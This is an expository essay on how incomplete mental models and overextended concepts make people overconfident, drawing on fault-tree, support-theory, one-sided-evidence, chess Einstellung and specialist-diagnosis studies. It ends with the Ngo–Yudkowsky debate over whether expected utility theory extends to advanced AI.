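Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people. That slightly understates how well the mechanics did. The probability they gave to "all other problems" rose from 6% to 22%, when it should have reached 44%, so they moved about two-fifths of the missing probability to the right place. Students given the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. The comparison is rough, because there were only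 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

The mechanics repair ignition systems for a living, so they knew that ignition systems fail. They must have failed to think of this, or given it too little weight, when the diagram didn't mention it. In the terms that Walters and colleagues use, a prompt would have retrieved that knowledge.

The students' mistake resembles Ruth's with the conjuror's coins, because they kept the odds between the listed causes about right. With the full tree, they blamed batteries 1.37 times as often as fuel systems. With the first pruned tree the ratio was 1.40, but they gave the two causes far too much of the total. They preserved the odds less well with the other pruned tree, where the ratio of starting-system to ignition failures fell from 1.35 to 1.04.

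### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of one hypothesis, *A*, against its alternative, *B*, is *A*'s share of the total:

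judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

The theory depends on a distinction that Brenner and Koehler describe between explicit disjunctions, which list their components, and implicit ones, which do not. For example, "all other problems" is implicit, while "a faulty starter, a bad ignition, mischief or any other problem" is explicit. Both cover the same failures, but the explicit version usually has more support, because it reminds people of cases they would not have thought of or makes those cases more salient.

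The students' figures show how large the effect can be. In the full tree, the battery, fuel and engine branches received 53% and everything else received 47%, including 8% for "all other problems". In the pruned tree, those three branches received 86% and "all other problems" received 14%, though it now also covered starter motors, ignition systems and vandals. If the three branches had 53 units of support in both trees, "all other problems" had 8 units in the full tree and 53 × 14/86, or about 9, in the pruned one, so the students answered almost as if the causes removed from the tree did not exist.

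According to the theory, describing a hypothesis in more detail should raise its judged probability, and describing its rivals in more detail should lower it. People do judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes". When people judge several mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities also tend to add up to more than 100%, because they compare each specific possibility with a vague remainder.

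People with relevant experience show the effect too. In one test, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person had left than those who first went through scenarios inside the area. A planner who doesn't spell out such possibilities could keep his teams in the wrong place for too long.

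A more charitable explanation of the fault-tree result is that when an expert's diagram names only three causes, people might reasonably assume those are the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, call this explanation credibility and compare it with availability and ambiguity. Availability means that people cannot easily bring the missing causes to mind. Ambiguity means that the borders between categories are vague. If the tree had no ignition branch, for example, someone might count a corroded ignition cable as a battery problem and give the battery a higher figure without having forgotten anything. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

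Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take a description as a hint by asking them to think of the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake their own telephone number for a clue from the researchers, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Trust in the researcher may have contributed to the fault-tree result, but the effect can occur without it.

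Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999) found that spelling out a possibility with improbable examples can make it seem less likely rather than more likely. The theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for them. People who know little about either possibility could produce a total below 100% by giving both a low figure. Ignorance would then be lowering their confidence, though in a way that breaks the rules of probability.

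### Hearing one side

People's everyday information is also incomplete. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that reported 486 deaths by homicide and 48 by suicide over the same months, at a time when suicide killed more Americans than homicide did. In one of the group's calibration experiments, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Across 41 causes of death, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported in the newspapers was about 0.70. Slovic and colleagues point out that this does not prove the newspapers misled anyone, because editors may also print what their readers already consider important.

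Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, studied people who knew what information they had not seen. Students at San Jose State University read about six legal disputes: two civil cases, two criminal cases and two child custody cases. Some acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. The others read a paragraph of background, either alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

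For every case, the instructions reminded these students that the jurors had more information than they did. The missing arguments were also easy to guess, because they contained no facts beyond those in the background. In a custody dispute, for example, someone who reads that the father can provide better for the child can guess that the mother will mention how much time she has for the child.

The students didn't allow enough for the arguments they hadn't read. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors predicted 11.3. The bias was largest in disputes where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. When the jury was nearly unanimous, reading only one side made little difference.

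Brenner and colleagues measured confidence by asking for a range that was 90% sure to contain the number of votes. Students who had only one side's arguments gave ranges 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for the jurors, who had both sides' arguments. The difference is small, but the students' ranges should have been wider, because both groups had to guess how other people would vote and the students also had to guess what the other side would say. The students were not more accurate either. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, against 18 for the jurors. Those who read only the defendant's did as well as the jurors.

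### The illusion of information adequacy

A more recent experiment asked people directly whether they had enough information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, recruited 1,261 Americans online to read an article about a school whose water supply was running out. The school could merge with another or stay put and hope for rain. The full version, which 252 people read, gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and either the three arguments for merging or the three for staying separate, without being told that there were more.

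Everyone recommended a course of action. In the full-information group, 55% favoured merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against.

People with half the arguments rated their information just as adequate as people with all of them did, and felt just as competent to decide. The difference in adequacy ratings was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.02. But the adequacy rating combined five questions, about whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. An article can be relevant and trustworthy and still leave out half the arguments, so the rating is an imperfect measure of whether people thought they had everything they needed. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that later studies ask about quantity alone. A separate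 question on whether people understood enough of the key details gave similar results, with every group averaging about two-thirds of the way up the scale.

When asked whether they still had questions about important details, participants in all groups answered near the middle of the scale. They apparently knew that they were missing something, but those who were missing more did not notice that they were missing more.

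People who had read one side were also more confident that their recommendation was the smartest one, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 in the full-information group. Since there is no correct answer about an imaginary school, this doesn't show that either group was badly calibrated. Participants also estimated how many people would make the same choice, which is closer to a checkable claim. Those who had read only the case for keeping the schools separate guessed 65% on average. About 77% of this group chose to keep them separate, compared with 45% of the fully informed participants, so whether 65% was too high depends on whom they were imagining.

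Half of the people with one-sided articles then read a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to stick to their first opinion, as people had done in a 1979 study of attitudes to capital punishment. Most did keep their recommendation (64% in one group and 68% in the other), but enough changed their minds that 52% now favoured merging, close to the 55% among people who had read both sides' arguments from the start. Their average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

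This result helps to show whether people are overconfident because they favour their own side or because they are missing the opposing arguments, which a calibration gap alone can't show. If the participants had already made up their minds and were dismissing whatever didn't suit them, the second article should have had little effect. It had about as much effect as if they had read it first, which suggests that they had been missing the opposing arguments and were willing to use them. The topic made this easy, because nobody had a prior opinion about the school. Opinions on capital punishment are much older and stronger, and favouring one's own side may still explain overconfidence there.

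A fair criticism is that the participants could not have known about the arguments they had not seen. Gehlbach and colleagues reply that people are often in this position in real life. Their example is a driver who honks at a car for not moving off from a stop sign, then sees a mother pushing a pram across the road. But a reader who sees three advantages of a merger and no disadvantages might still suspect that it has drawbacks. The students in the legal experiment knew that they hadn't seen all the arguments, so their behaviour is better evidence of neglect.

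In both experiments the fully informed group had read conflicting arguments, which could explain its lower confidence. Brenner and colleagues note that people tend to be more confident when their information is consistent, and their own data fit this. If having less information made people surer, the students who read only the background and no arguments should have given the narrowest ranges, but their ranges averaged 10.8 votes, between those of the other two groups. So the experiments show that people failed to expect conflicting arguments, not that knowing less makes people more confident in general. The jurors had doubts partly because they heard a good case on each side, and a student who knew that the other side had a case could have felt some of that doubt before hearing it.

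### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied how complete people think their own models are. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Many people discovered while writing that they did not know how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

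The illusion was much weaker, or absent, for other kinds of knowledge. People who had to name capital cities, describe a procedure such as baking biscuits, or retell the plot of a film predicted more accurately how well they would do. One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they can name a capital, whereas a causal explanation has no obvious end point. A person who can picture the handle, the tank and the float of a toilet may mistake this for knowing how they work together. In the terms used for the driver with the frozen battery, her model has the parts but lacks the links between them.

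This matters for overconfidence only if people's opinions depend on how well they think they understand a subject. Philip Fernbach, who later worked with Walters on known unknowns, tested this with Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman (2013). They asked Americans for their views on policies such as sanctions on Iran and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then had them explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their opinion did not become more moderate. In another experiment, people who had explained a policy they felt strongly about were less likely to donate a bonus payment to a group campaigning for their side.

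The second half of this finding did not replicate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) registered their plans in advance and ran three replications with more than a thousand participants in total. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before.

This result is awkward for the idea that incomplete models cause overconfidence. If people hold firm opinions because they overrate their understanding, the opinions should soften once they see how little they understand. A defender could answer that supporting a policy is different from being confident in a prediction. Someone may support carbon limits because she thinks polluters ought to pay, and still think so after finding that she can't explain how permits are traded. Her position then rests on something outside the model, much as a fallback probability does. A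 better test would be to ask how sure she is that the limits would cut emissions by a given amount, and see whether her confidence falls after she tries to explain how they work.

### More information, more confidence

More information made people more overconfident in a well-known study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp (1965), although the experiments described so far suggest it as a remedy. Oskamp gave 32 judges, ranging from undergraduates to clinical psychologists, a case history of one young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated their confidence. Between the first instalment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, where guessing would have given 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 to 25 percentage points.

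Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie (2008) asked people who knew a lot about American college football to predict the results of games from statistics about the teams, which arrived in batches of six. The participants' confidence kept rising with each batch, but their accuracy did not keep pace. Tsai and colleagues argued that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use so many facts at once. Thirty statistics may well contain more information about a game than six, but a person cannot combine thirty numbers in her head as a computer could.

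Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, varied what people knew about a subject as well as what they knew about each case. Their 86 undergraduate participants diagnosed imaginary patients by choosing from four illnesses and rated their confidence. They received the symptoms in three stages, much as Oskamp had presented information in instalments. One group had no medical information beyond the symptoms. A second group studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third group kept the sheet throughout.

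The five-minute group was the most overconfident. Averaged over the three stages, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 33 percentage points, compared with 16 in the group without a sheet and 6 in the group that kept it. Its diagnoses were correct 9 points less often than those of either other group, which accounts for more than half of the difference in overconfidence between it and the group without a sheet. Perhaps people half remembered the list and chose the wrong illness as a result.

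The same students then diagnosed six new patients, this time choosing after each stage whether to see more symptoms. Accuracy no longer differed between the groups, but the five-minute group was still 12 points more overconfident than the group without a sheet and 19 points more than the group that kept the sheet. After seeing the first symptoms, the five-minute group asked for more information in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who have just read a short article about their symptoms may be the least likely to look for more information.

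The groups were small and made up of students from one American college, and Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data. Keeping the sheet let people check their guesses as well as adding to their knowledge, so the comparison with the five-minute group may be between looking things up and relying on memory. The experiment also did not clearly reproduce Oskamp's result. Average overconfidence rose from 15 to 19 to 21 points as the symptoms accumulated, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

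### Adding facts and adding possibilities

These results seem to conflict. The students with the pruned tree were too sure that the battery was at fault because their picture left out other causes, but Oskamp's judges became too sure of their answers as they learned more about the patient. If overconfidence came only from having an incomplete model, the judges should have become less overconfident with every instalment.

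However, the full fault tree added possibilities, which reduced the probability assigned to the existing branches, whereas Oskamp's instalments added facts about a man to questions whose possible answers were all given from the start. A fact can fit several answers, and a judge who already leans towards one of them may count it in that answer's favour without noticing that it fits the others equally well.

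*Support Theory* also predicts that the probabilities people give to competing hypotheses will add up to even more than usual when the evidence is compatible with all of them. Suppose a detective has four suspects in a theft and learns that each of them was in debt. This makes each one look guiltier when she considers him alone, but it doesn't help her choose between them. If she is thinking mainly about the first suspect, she will become surer that he did it without being any more likely to be right.

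The other experiments mostly fit this distinction. The second article about the school added arguments for the rival course of action, and confidence fell. The sheet of diseases gave students links between symptoms and illnesses but no new possibilities, since each case already listed the four illnesses. A fever, for example, could now count as a reason for choosing measles. Students who could go back to the sheet could also see which other illnesses cause a fever.

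In the earlier formula, new information can change *p*, the model's own answer, or *m*, the chance that the model applies. People in these experiments seem to have responded to *p*, as judged from the information in front of them, and paid little attention to *m*. Oskamp's judges treated a longer case history as a better basis for their answers, although it hardly improved them. For the students who predicted the jurors' votes, *m* was the chance that one side's arguments were a fair guide to the result. The students' ranges were narrower than the jurors', despite repeated reminders that the jurors had more information.

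Oskamp's result also fits the older explanation of overconfidence, that people choose an answer early and then read every later detail as confirmation. Both explanations may be true of the same person. A judge who has thought of only one explanation for a patient's behaviour will find that most new details agree with it, even if he reads them fairly, because he has nothing else to compare them with.

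## How people stretch a favoured concept too far

People can carry a favourite explanation from one subject to another, where it may not apply. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this the law of the instrument and gave the example of a small boy with a hammer, who will find that everything needs hammering. Kaplan was thinking of scientists who choose problems to suit the techniques they know. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the better-known version, in which a man whose only tool is a hammer treats everything as a nail.

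Some theories can solve problems beyond the ones that prompted them, an ability the physicist David Deutsch calls "reach" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In his example, a Greek myth attributes winter to a goddess's grief for her daughter, which accounts for winter in Greece but wrongly implies that the whole world is cold at once. The tilt of the Earth's axis accounts for winter in Greece and also implies that Australia has summer at the same time.

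In the earlier formula, *m* was the chance that a model applies to the question. People stretch a concept too far when they estimate *m* from cases where the concept worked and then use the same figure for cases of a different kind.

### How the stretching happens

In *Hypocognition*, Wu and Dunning (2018) imagine a factory whose workers have become less productive. An economist might blame the incentives, a psychologist might think the workers no longer identify with their jobs, and a sociologist might see a breakdown in social norms. Suppose the economist has just come from a call centre where output rose after he changed the bonus scheme, so his focus on incentives has worked once, on a case that suited it.

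He knows a dozen ways in which pay can go wrong but very little about machinery or morale, so incentives are the only explanation he can work out in detail. He asks about pay, and his notes describe older workers who have stopped helping new ones as "staff with no reward for training". When he finds that the bonus depends on the number of units produced, regardless of defects, he takes this as confirmation. He doesn't ask about the glue, so he never learns that the factory switched to a cheaper one in March.

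The flaw in the bonus scheme is weak evidence. Suppose he would certainly find a flaw like this if pay were to blame, but would also find one in 80% of factories where it wasn't. Finding one then multiplies the odds that pay is to blame by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If he started at 30%, he should now be at about 35%. But he is likely to count the discovery as a success, and if output happens to recover after he changes the bonus, he will be even more confident at the next firm. Forecasters who rely on one big idea, whom Philip Tetlock calls hedgehogs, may work in a similar way.

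Wu and Dunning call the lack of a concept hypocognition and the overuse of one hypercognition. Both ideas come from the anthropologist Robert Levy, who noticed that Tahitians who had suffered a painful loss spoke of feeling sick or strange and had no concept of lasting grief. Wu and Dunning argue that hypocognition leads to hypercognition, since people who lack the right concept will use the closest familiar one. They support this with examples more than with direct tests.

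Self-esteem is one example. Many people in Western countries believe that high self-esteem leads to success and health and that low self-esteem leads to violence and cheating. People with high self-esteem do tend to say they are happier, but researchers have struggled to establish most of the other effects. Self-interest is another. People reinterpret generous acts as selfish much more readily than selfish acts as generous, so hardly any behaviour could count against the idea that everyone is selfish.

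### Chess players and a familiar checkmate

The best evidence that a familiar idea can hide a better one comes from chess research that builds on a 1942 study by the psychologist Abraham Luchins. He asked people to measure out water with three jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one problem in which the jugs held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 and pour off 3 twice. After several problems like this, Luchins set one that looked similar but had only a simpler solution, such as filling a 28-unit jug and pouring off 3 to get 25. Many people said it was impossible, but others who had not practised the longer method solved it quickly.

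Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a test of whether it affects experts. Strong chess players saw a position with two ways to win: the smothered mate, which takes five moves and which all good players know, and a less familiar mate in three. They had to find the shortest win. They all spotted the smothered mate quickly and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who failed to find it then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

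| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. The familiar idea therefore cost them about three standard deviations of skill, and a player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. (The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players says less, because both groups scored zero.)

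*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the shorter win when the smothered mate was available, and everybody did when it wasn't. Players who had the smothered mate available said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in it, and they spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win.

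The old idea also distracted players after it no longer worked. Experts who saw only the second version of the position solved it in 37 seconds, while those who had already struggled with the first version took 78 seconds.

According to Bilalić and colleagues, familiar features of a problem bring a method to mind, which then directs people's attention to information relevant to that method. People mostly look at the evidence that suits their first idea, while believing they are considering the evidence with an open mind. This can affect even simple perception. In a 1949 experiment, people who saw a black three of hearts for as long as a second often reported it as red. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why doctors and scientists overlook evidence against their theories. This claim is much broader than experiments on chess players can support, and the researchers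 leave it to future work.

The Einstellung effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of experts and novices. When a familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

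So people will drop a familiar idea if they can see that it fails, but they are more likely to keep one that gives a passable answer. A chess player can often see within a few moves that an idea loses. The economist at the factory may have to wait a year to find out whether his new bonus scheme works, and a poor result could have several explanations.

### Doctors and their specialties

*Medical errors as a result of specialization* (Hashem, Chi and Friedman, 2003) tested whether doctors tend to diagnose cases from outside their specialty as belonging to it. Thirty-two doctors from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They thought of more possible diagnoses within their own specialty than outside it, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. According to Wu and Dunning's summary, cardiologists were more likely than infectious disease specialists to diagnose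 heart disease, and infectious disease specialists were more likely than blood or digestive specialists to diagnose an infection.

Specialists may give higher probabilities to diseases in their own field because they can think of more diagnoses there, as support theory would predict. A cardiologist who considers five specific heart conditions and "some kind of infection" will probably overestimate the chance of heart disease, much as the students given the pruned fault tree blamed the battery too often.

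A specialist's habits may also be right for her own clinic but wrong elsewhere. Suppose certain symptoms are twice as likely in people with heart disease as in people without it. In a cardiology clinic where 60% of patients have heart disease, a patient with these symptoms has a 75% chance of having it. On a general ward where 10% have it, the chance is 18%. A cardiologist who says 75% in both places is well calibrated in the clinic and badly overconfident on the ward, even though she knows as much about hearts in both.

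Having a specialist concept is not always worse than lacking it. Wu and Dunning also cite a study that compared doctors' diagnoses of depression with a standard assessment. Psychiatrists diagnosed depression too often, and primary care doctors too rarely.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

A new case can seem to fit a familiar concept simply because it sounds familiar. In the first experiment in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

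The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology. It was just as strong when the researchers warned participants that some items were fictitious, which suggests that people were not simply trying to impress. In the last study, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed to recognise more places that do not exist. This is the best evidence that feeling like an expert causes the false claims, because the researchers changed how knowledgeable people felt.

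Wu and Dunning suggest that people work out an answer from whatever they already know. Someone who has never heard of Barjolet cheese may think that the name sounds French, and that they like French cheese. This kind of guess is often useful, but people may mistake it for knowledge of the cheese.

Atir and colleagues later combined 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic overclaimed somewhat less (OBHDP, 2024). Beginners may be especially at risk. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory teaching makes people feel more expert and gives them a basic framework into which they can fit wrong interpretations of things they don't know. Something similar may have happened to the students in the earlier diagnosis experiment, who were the most overconfident after studying a list of diseases for five minutes.

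### Experts outside their field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) discusses experts who judge matters outside their competence. One of them, Linus Pauling, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When studies failed to find these benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

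An expert, in Ballantyne's sense, needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. But many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers have to draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who knows this and answers on her own knows that she lacks some of the relevant evidence or skills. Ballantyne argues that she should be less confident unless she has a good reason to think her answer is safe.

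Ballantyne considers three such reasons: the other fields might have nothing relevant to offer, the geologist's own evidence might settle the question, or her skills might transfer to the other fields. He thinks experts are seldom entitled to any of these. For example, an expert needs some knowledge of a field to judge that it is worthless, and if the geologist's evidence settled the question, it would be odd for specialists to still be arguing about it.

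The geologist doesn't have to consult every possible source. A mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can skip another test that takes several hours, because he knows the short one is good enough. But the geologist knows that her question needs evidence from other fields, so she can't rely on geology alone.

Some knowledge does transfer. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, which other researchers repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at an underwater target. Some of the boys first learned how light bends at the surface, which makes the target appear to be somewhere else. When the experimenters changed the depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target. They knew why aiming at the apparent position failed, so they could adjust when the size of the error changed. But moving the target to a new depth is a small change compared with moving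 from chemistry to cancer treatment.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that experts can justify judging outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also know whose views in the new field to take seriously. This condition is hard to meet for someone who lacks the field's concepts, because they may not be able to tell who understands those concepts.

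### A theory that may really generalise

If people never took a theory beyond the cases it came from, they would lose much of the benefit of having theories. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a theory that Yudkowsky thinks people are too slow to extend. Expected utility theory describes how to choose under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*), which represents how much it wants that outcome, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

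expected utility of *a* = sum, over all outcomes, of P(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*)

One argument for the theory is that agents who violate it waste resources. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one he prefers. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and is three pence poorer.

Yudkowsky expects an AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to choose roughly by weighing how much it values each outcome and how likely each one is. This is part of his case that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Ngo asked him what this theory of choice had successfully predicted in advance. Ngo said that people have often seen a theory fit existing data very well and overestimated how much the data supported it, and that asking for new predictions is the main protection against this mistake.

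Ngo accepted that consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their results, is an important idea. But he suspected that expected utility was precise only in simple, artificial settings, and that people relied on vague intuitions to apply it elsewhere. He compared this to applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Money flows, and markets can be turbulent, but this is a metaphor, not a theory that could turn out to be wrong. He wanted a way to tell whether Yudkowsky had something better than a metaphor.

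Yudkowsky replied that expected utility theory makes many correct predictions, which seem unimpressive only because common sense made them first. For example, it predicts that if a new rule stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Similarly, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex. Everyone knew that already, but if evolution had not shaped people's minds, they might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

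He also argued that simple patterns carry over to very different situations. Human beings, for example, evolved to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the Moon. In his view, natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general problem-solving available, so anyone who refuses to theorise from them will end up using some other theory without admitting it. He would dismiss a proposed perpetual motion machine at once, but he did not claim that much certainty about AI. There he would say how things looked and stay alert for surprises.

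In the discussion that followed, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that some theories extend to many new cases and that people can learn to recognise them. There is evidence of a similar skill in physics. Wu and Dunning report that when researchers asked people to sort physics problems, novices grouped together problems that involved pulleys or slopes, while experts grouped them by principles such as the conservation of energy. But physics students can find out when they have misapplied a principle by checking their answers, and nobody trying to predict future AI has had that kind of practice.

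### The bacteria example

Wentworth also made an advance prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and other supplies. It can often turn substance A into B and B into A, which is useful when supplies vary. But doing both at once would waste energy, so the cell should switch one reaction off. Utility theory extends this to any number of substances. At any moment, it should be possible to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction that turns more value into less.

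Suppose a cell could turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, and each step used energy worth *e*. Write *v* for the value of a substance. For all three steps to be worthwhile, the values would have to satisfy

*v*(B) ≥ *v*(A) + *e*, *v*(C) ≥ *v*(B) + *e* and *v*(A) ≥ *v*(C) + *e*

Adding these together gives 0 ≥ 3*e*, which is impossible because energy is positive. At least one of the cell's steps should therefore be switched off. The man who keeps swapping his drinks breaks the same rule.

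Wentworth had not seen any experiments on this. He expected exceptions in cells' signalling systems, which may burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. Biochemists know of loops that seem to waste energy, called futile cycles, and some of these appear to produce heat or make a cell's response more sensitive. Wentworth expected that biologists who found an exception would usually discover that the cell was doing something useful they had missed.

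A reader objected that this sounded like a way to keep the theory whatever happened. Wentworth answered that it was another prediction, and that if biologists investigated an exception and found nothing new, this would count heavily against the theory. That is a good answer only if the investigation could find nothing. An imaginative biologist can suggest a purpose for almost any reaction, so somebody should say beforehand what would count as one. The test might be, for example, that cells with the loop disabled grow more slowly under some specified condition.

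Ngo called the example very useful and thought more like it could help settle the disagreement, though it is weak evidence about AI. Bacteria that waste energy tend to leave fewer descendants, and AI training may not discourage waste in the same way. Another reader suggested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as a closer case. Many of its methods use an equation that makes the value of each situation consistent with the values of the situations that could follow. But programmers build that consistency into those methods, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what capable systems will be like even if nobody designs them that way.

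### Who has to justify the extension

One reader of the debate argued that applying a theory to a new domain requires its own justification, even if the theory cannot be false. For example, two and two always make four, but mixing 50 millilitres of water with 50 of alcohol produces only about 96 millilitres, because the molecules pack together more closely. The commenter dxu replied that critics of such a theory should identify a specific difference between AI and the cases where the theory works, and show why it matters.

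Ngo thought that dxu had misplaced the burden of proof. People have proposed grand theories that link AI with capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution. If we had to accept every theory until somebody refuted it, we would have to accept all of these, and they are hard to refute because they are so flexible. For example, if AI ended all economic competition, someone who saw AI as the next stage of capitalism could answer that capitalism had always contained the seeds of its own destruction.

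Ngo has the stronger case, at least where outsiders are concerned. He agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions. But other people can't inspect those intuitions and need some evidence that they are reliable. Yudkowsky is right, however, that successful prediction isn't the only such evidence. He distinguished Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, from ideas like probability theory, which are more like mathematical tools. He said the right question about a tool is whether the thing in the world resembles the abstraction, which is close to what his critics were asking about AI.

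Yudkowsky also described a mistake of his own. In 2008 he had argued that AI could advance very rapidly by improving its own design. Over the next decade AI advanced faster than many people expected, but largely because companies trained neural networks with far more computing power. Yudkowsky maintained that the idea of self-improvement was sound, that he had always meant it for a later stage of AI, and that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that the argument was incorrect because it included an unstated premise that nothing else would make the idea less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud. A sound concept can still mislead someone who overlooks another cause, as when Lord Kelvin relied on the physics of heat conduction and misjudged the age of the Earth.

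### Telling real reach from overextension

Suppose a theory has worked in every case so far. A wide version implies that the theory will also work in a new domain, and a narrow version implies that it won't. Both versions fit the old cases equally well, so those cases cannot change the odds between them. This is why Yudkowsky's examples from everyday life could not settle his disagreement with Ngo. People look for ways around a rule, which is evidence that people plan, but this cannot favour the claim that AI systems will plan too over the claim that only people plan.

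Testing a theory in another new domain can help, because a theory with wide reach is more likely to pass. Suppose someone thinks the wide and narrow versions of expected utility theory are equally likely. She gives Wentworth's prediction about bacteria a 90% chance of holding if the wide version is true, and 60% if the narrow version is true, since biologists would expect cells to avoid waste anyway. Her probability for the wide version should then rise from 50% to 60% if the prediction holds, and fall to 20% if it fails. When a prediction is unsurprising, its failure can therefore lower a theory's probability much more than its success would raise it. A surprising prediction, such as summer in Australia during the Greek winter, provides stronger support when it holds.

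Another test of a theory is whether different people derive the same prediction from it. A firm could ask five economists, separately, how a new bonus scheme will affect output. If they all appeal to incentives but disagree about whether output will rise or fall, their predictions must depend on something besides the concept. If they agree, they may still be wrong, but the firm has a prediction to check.

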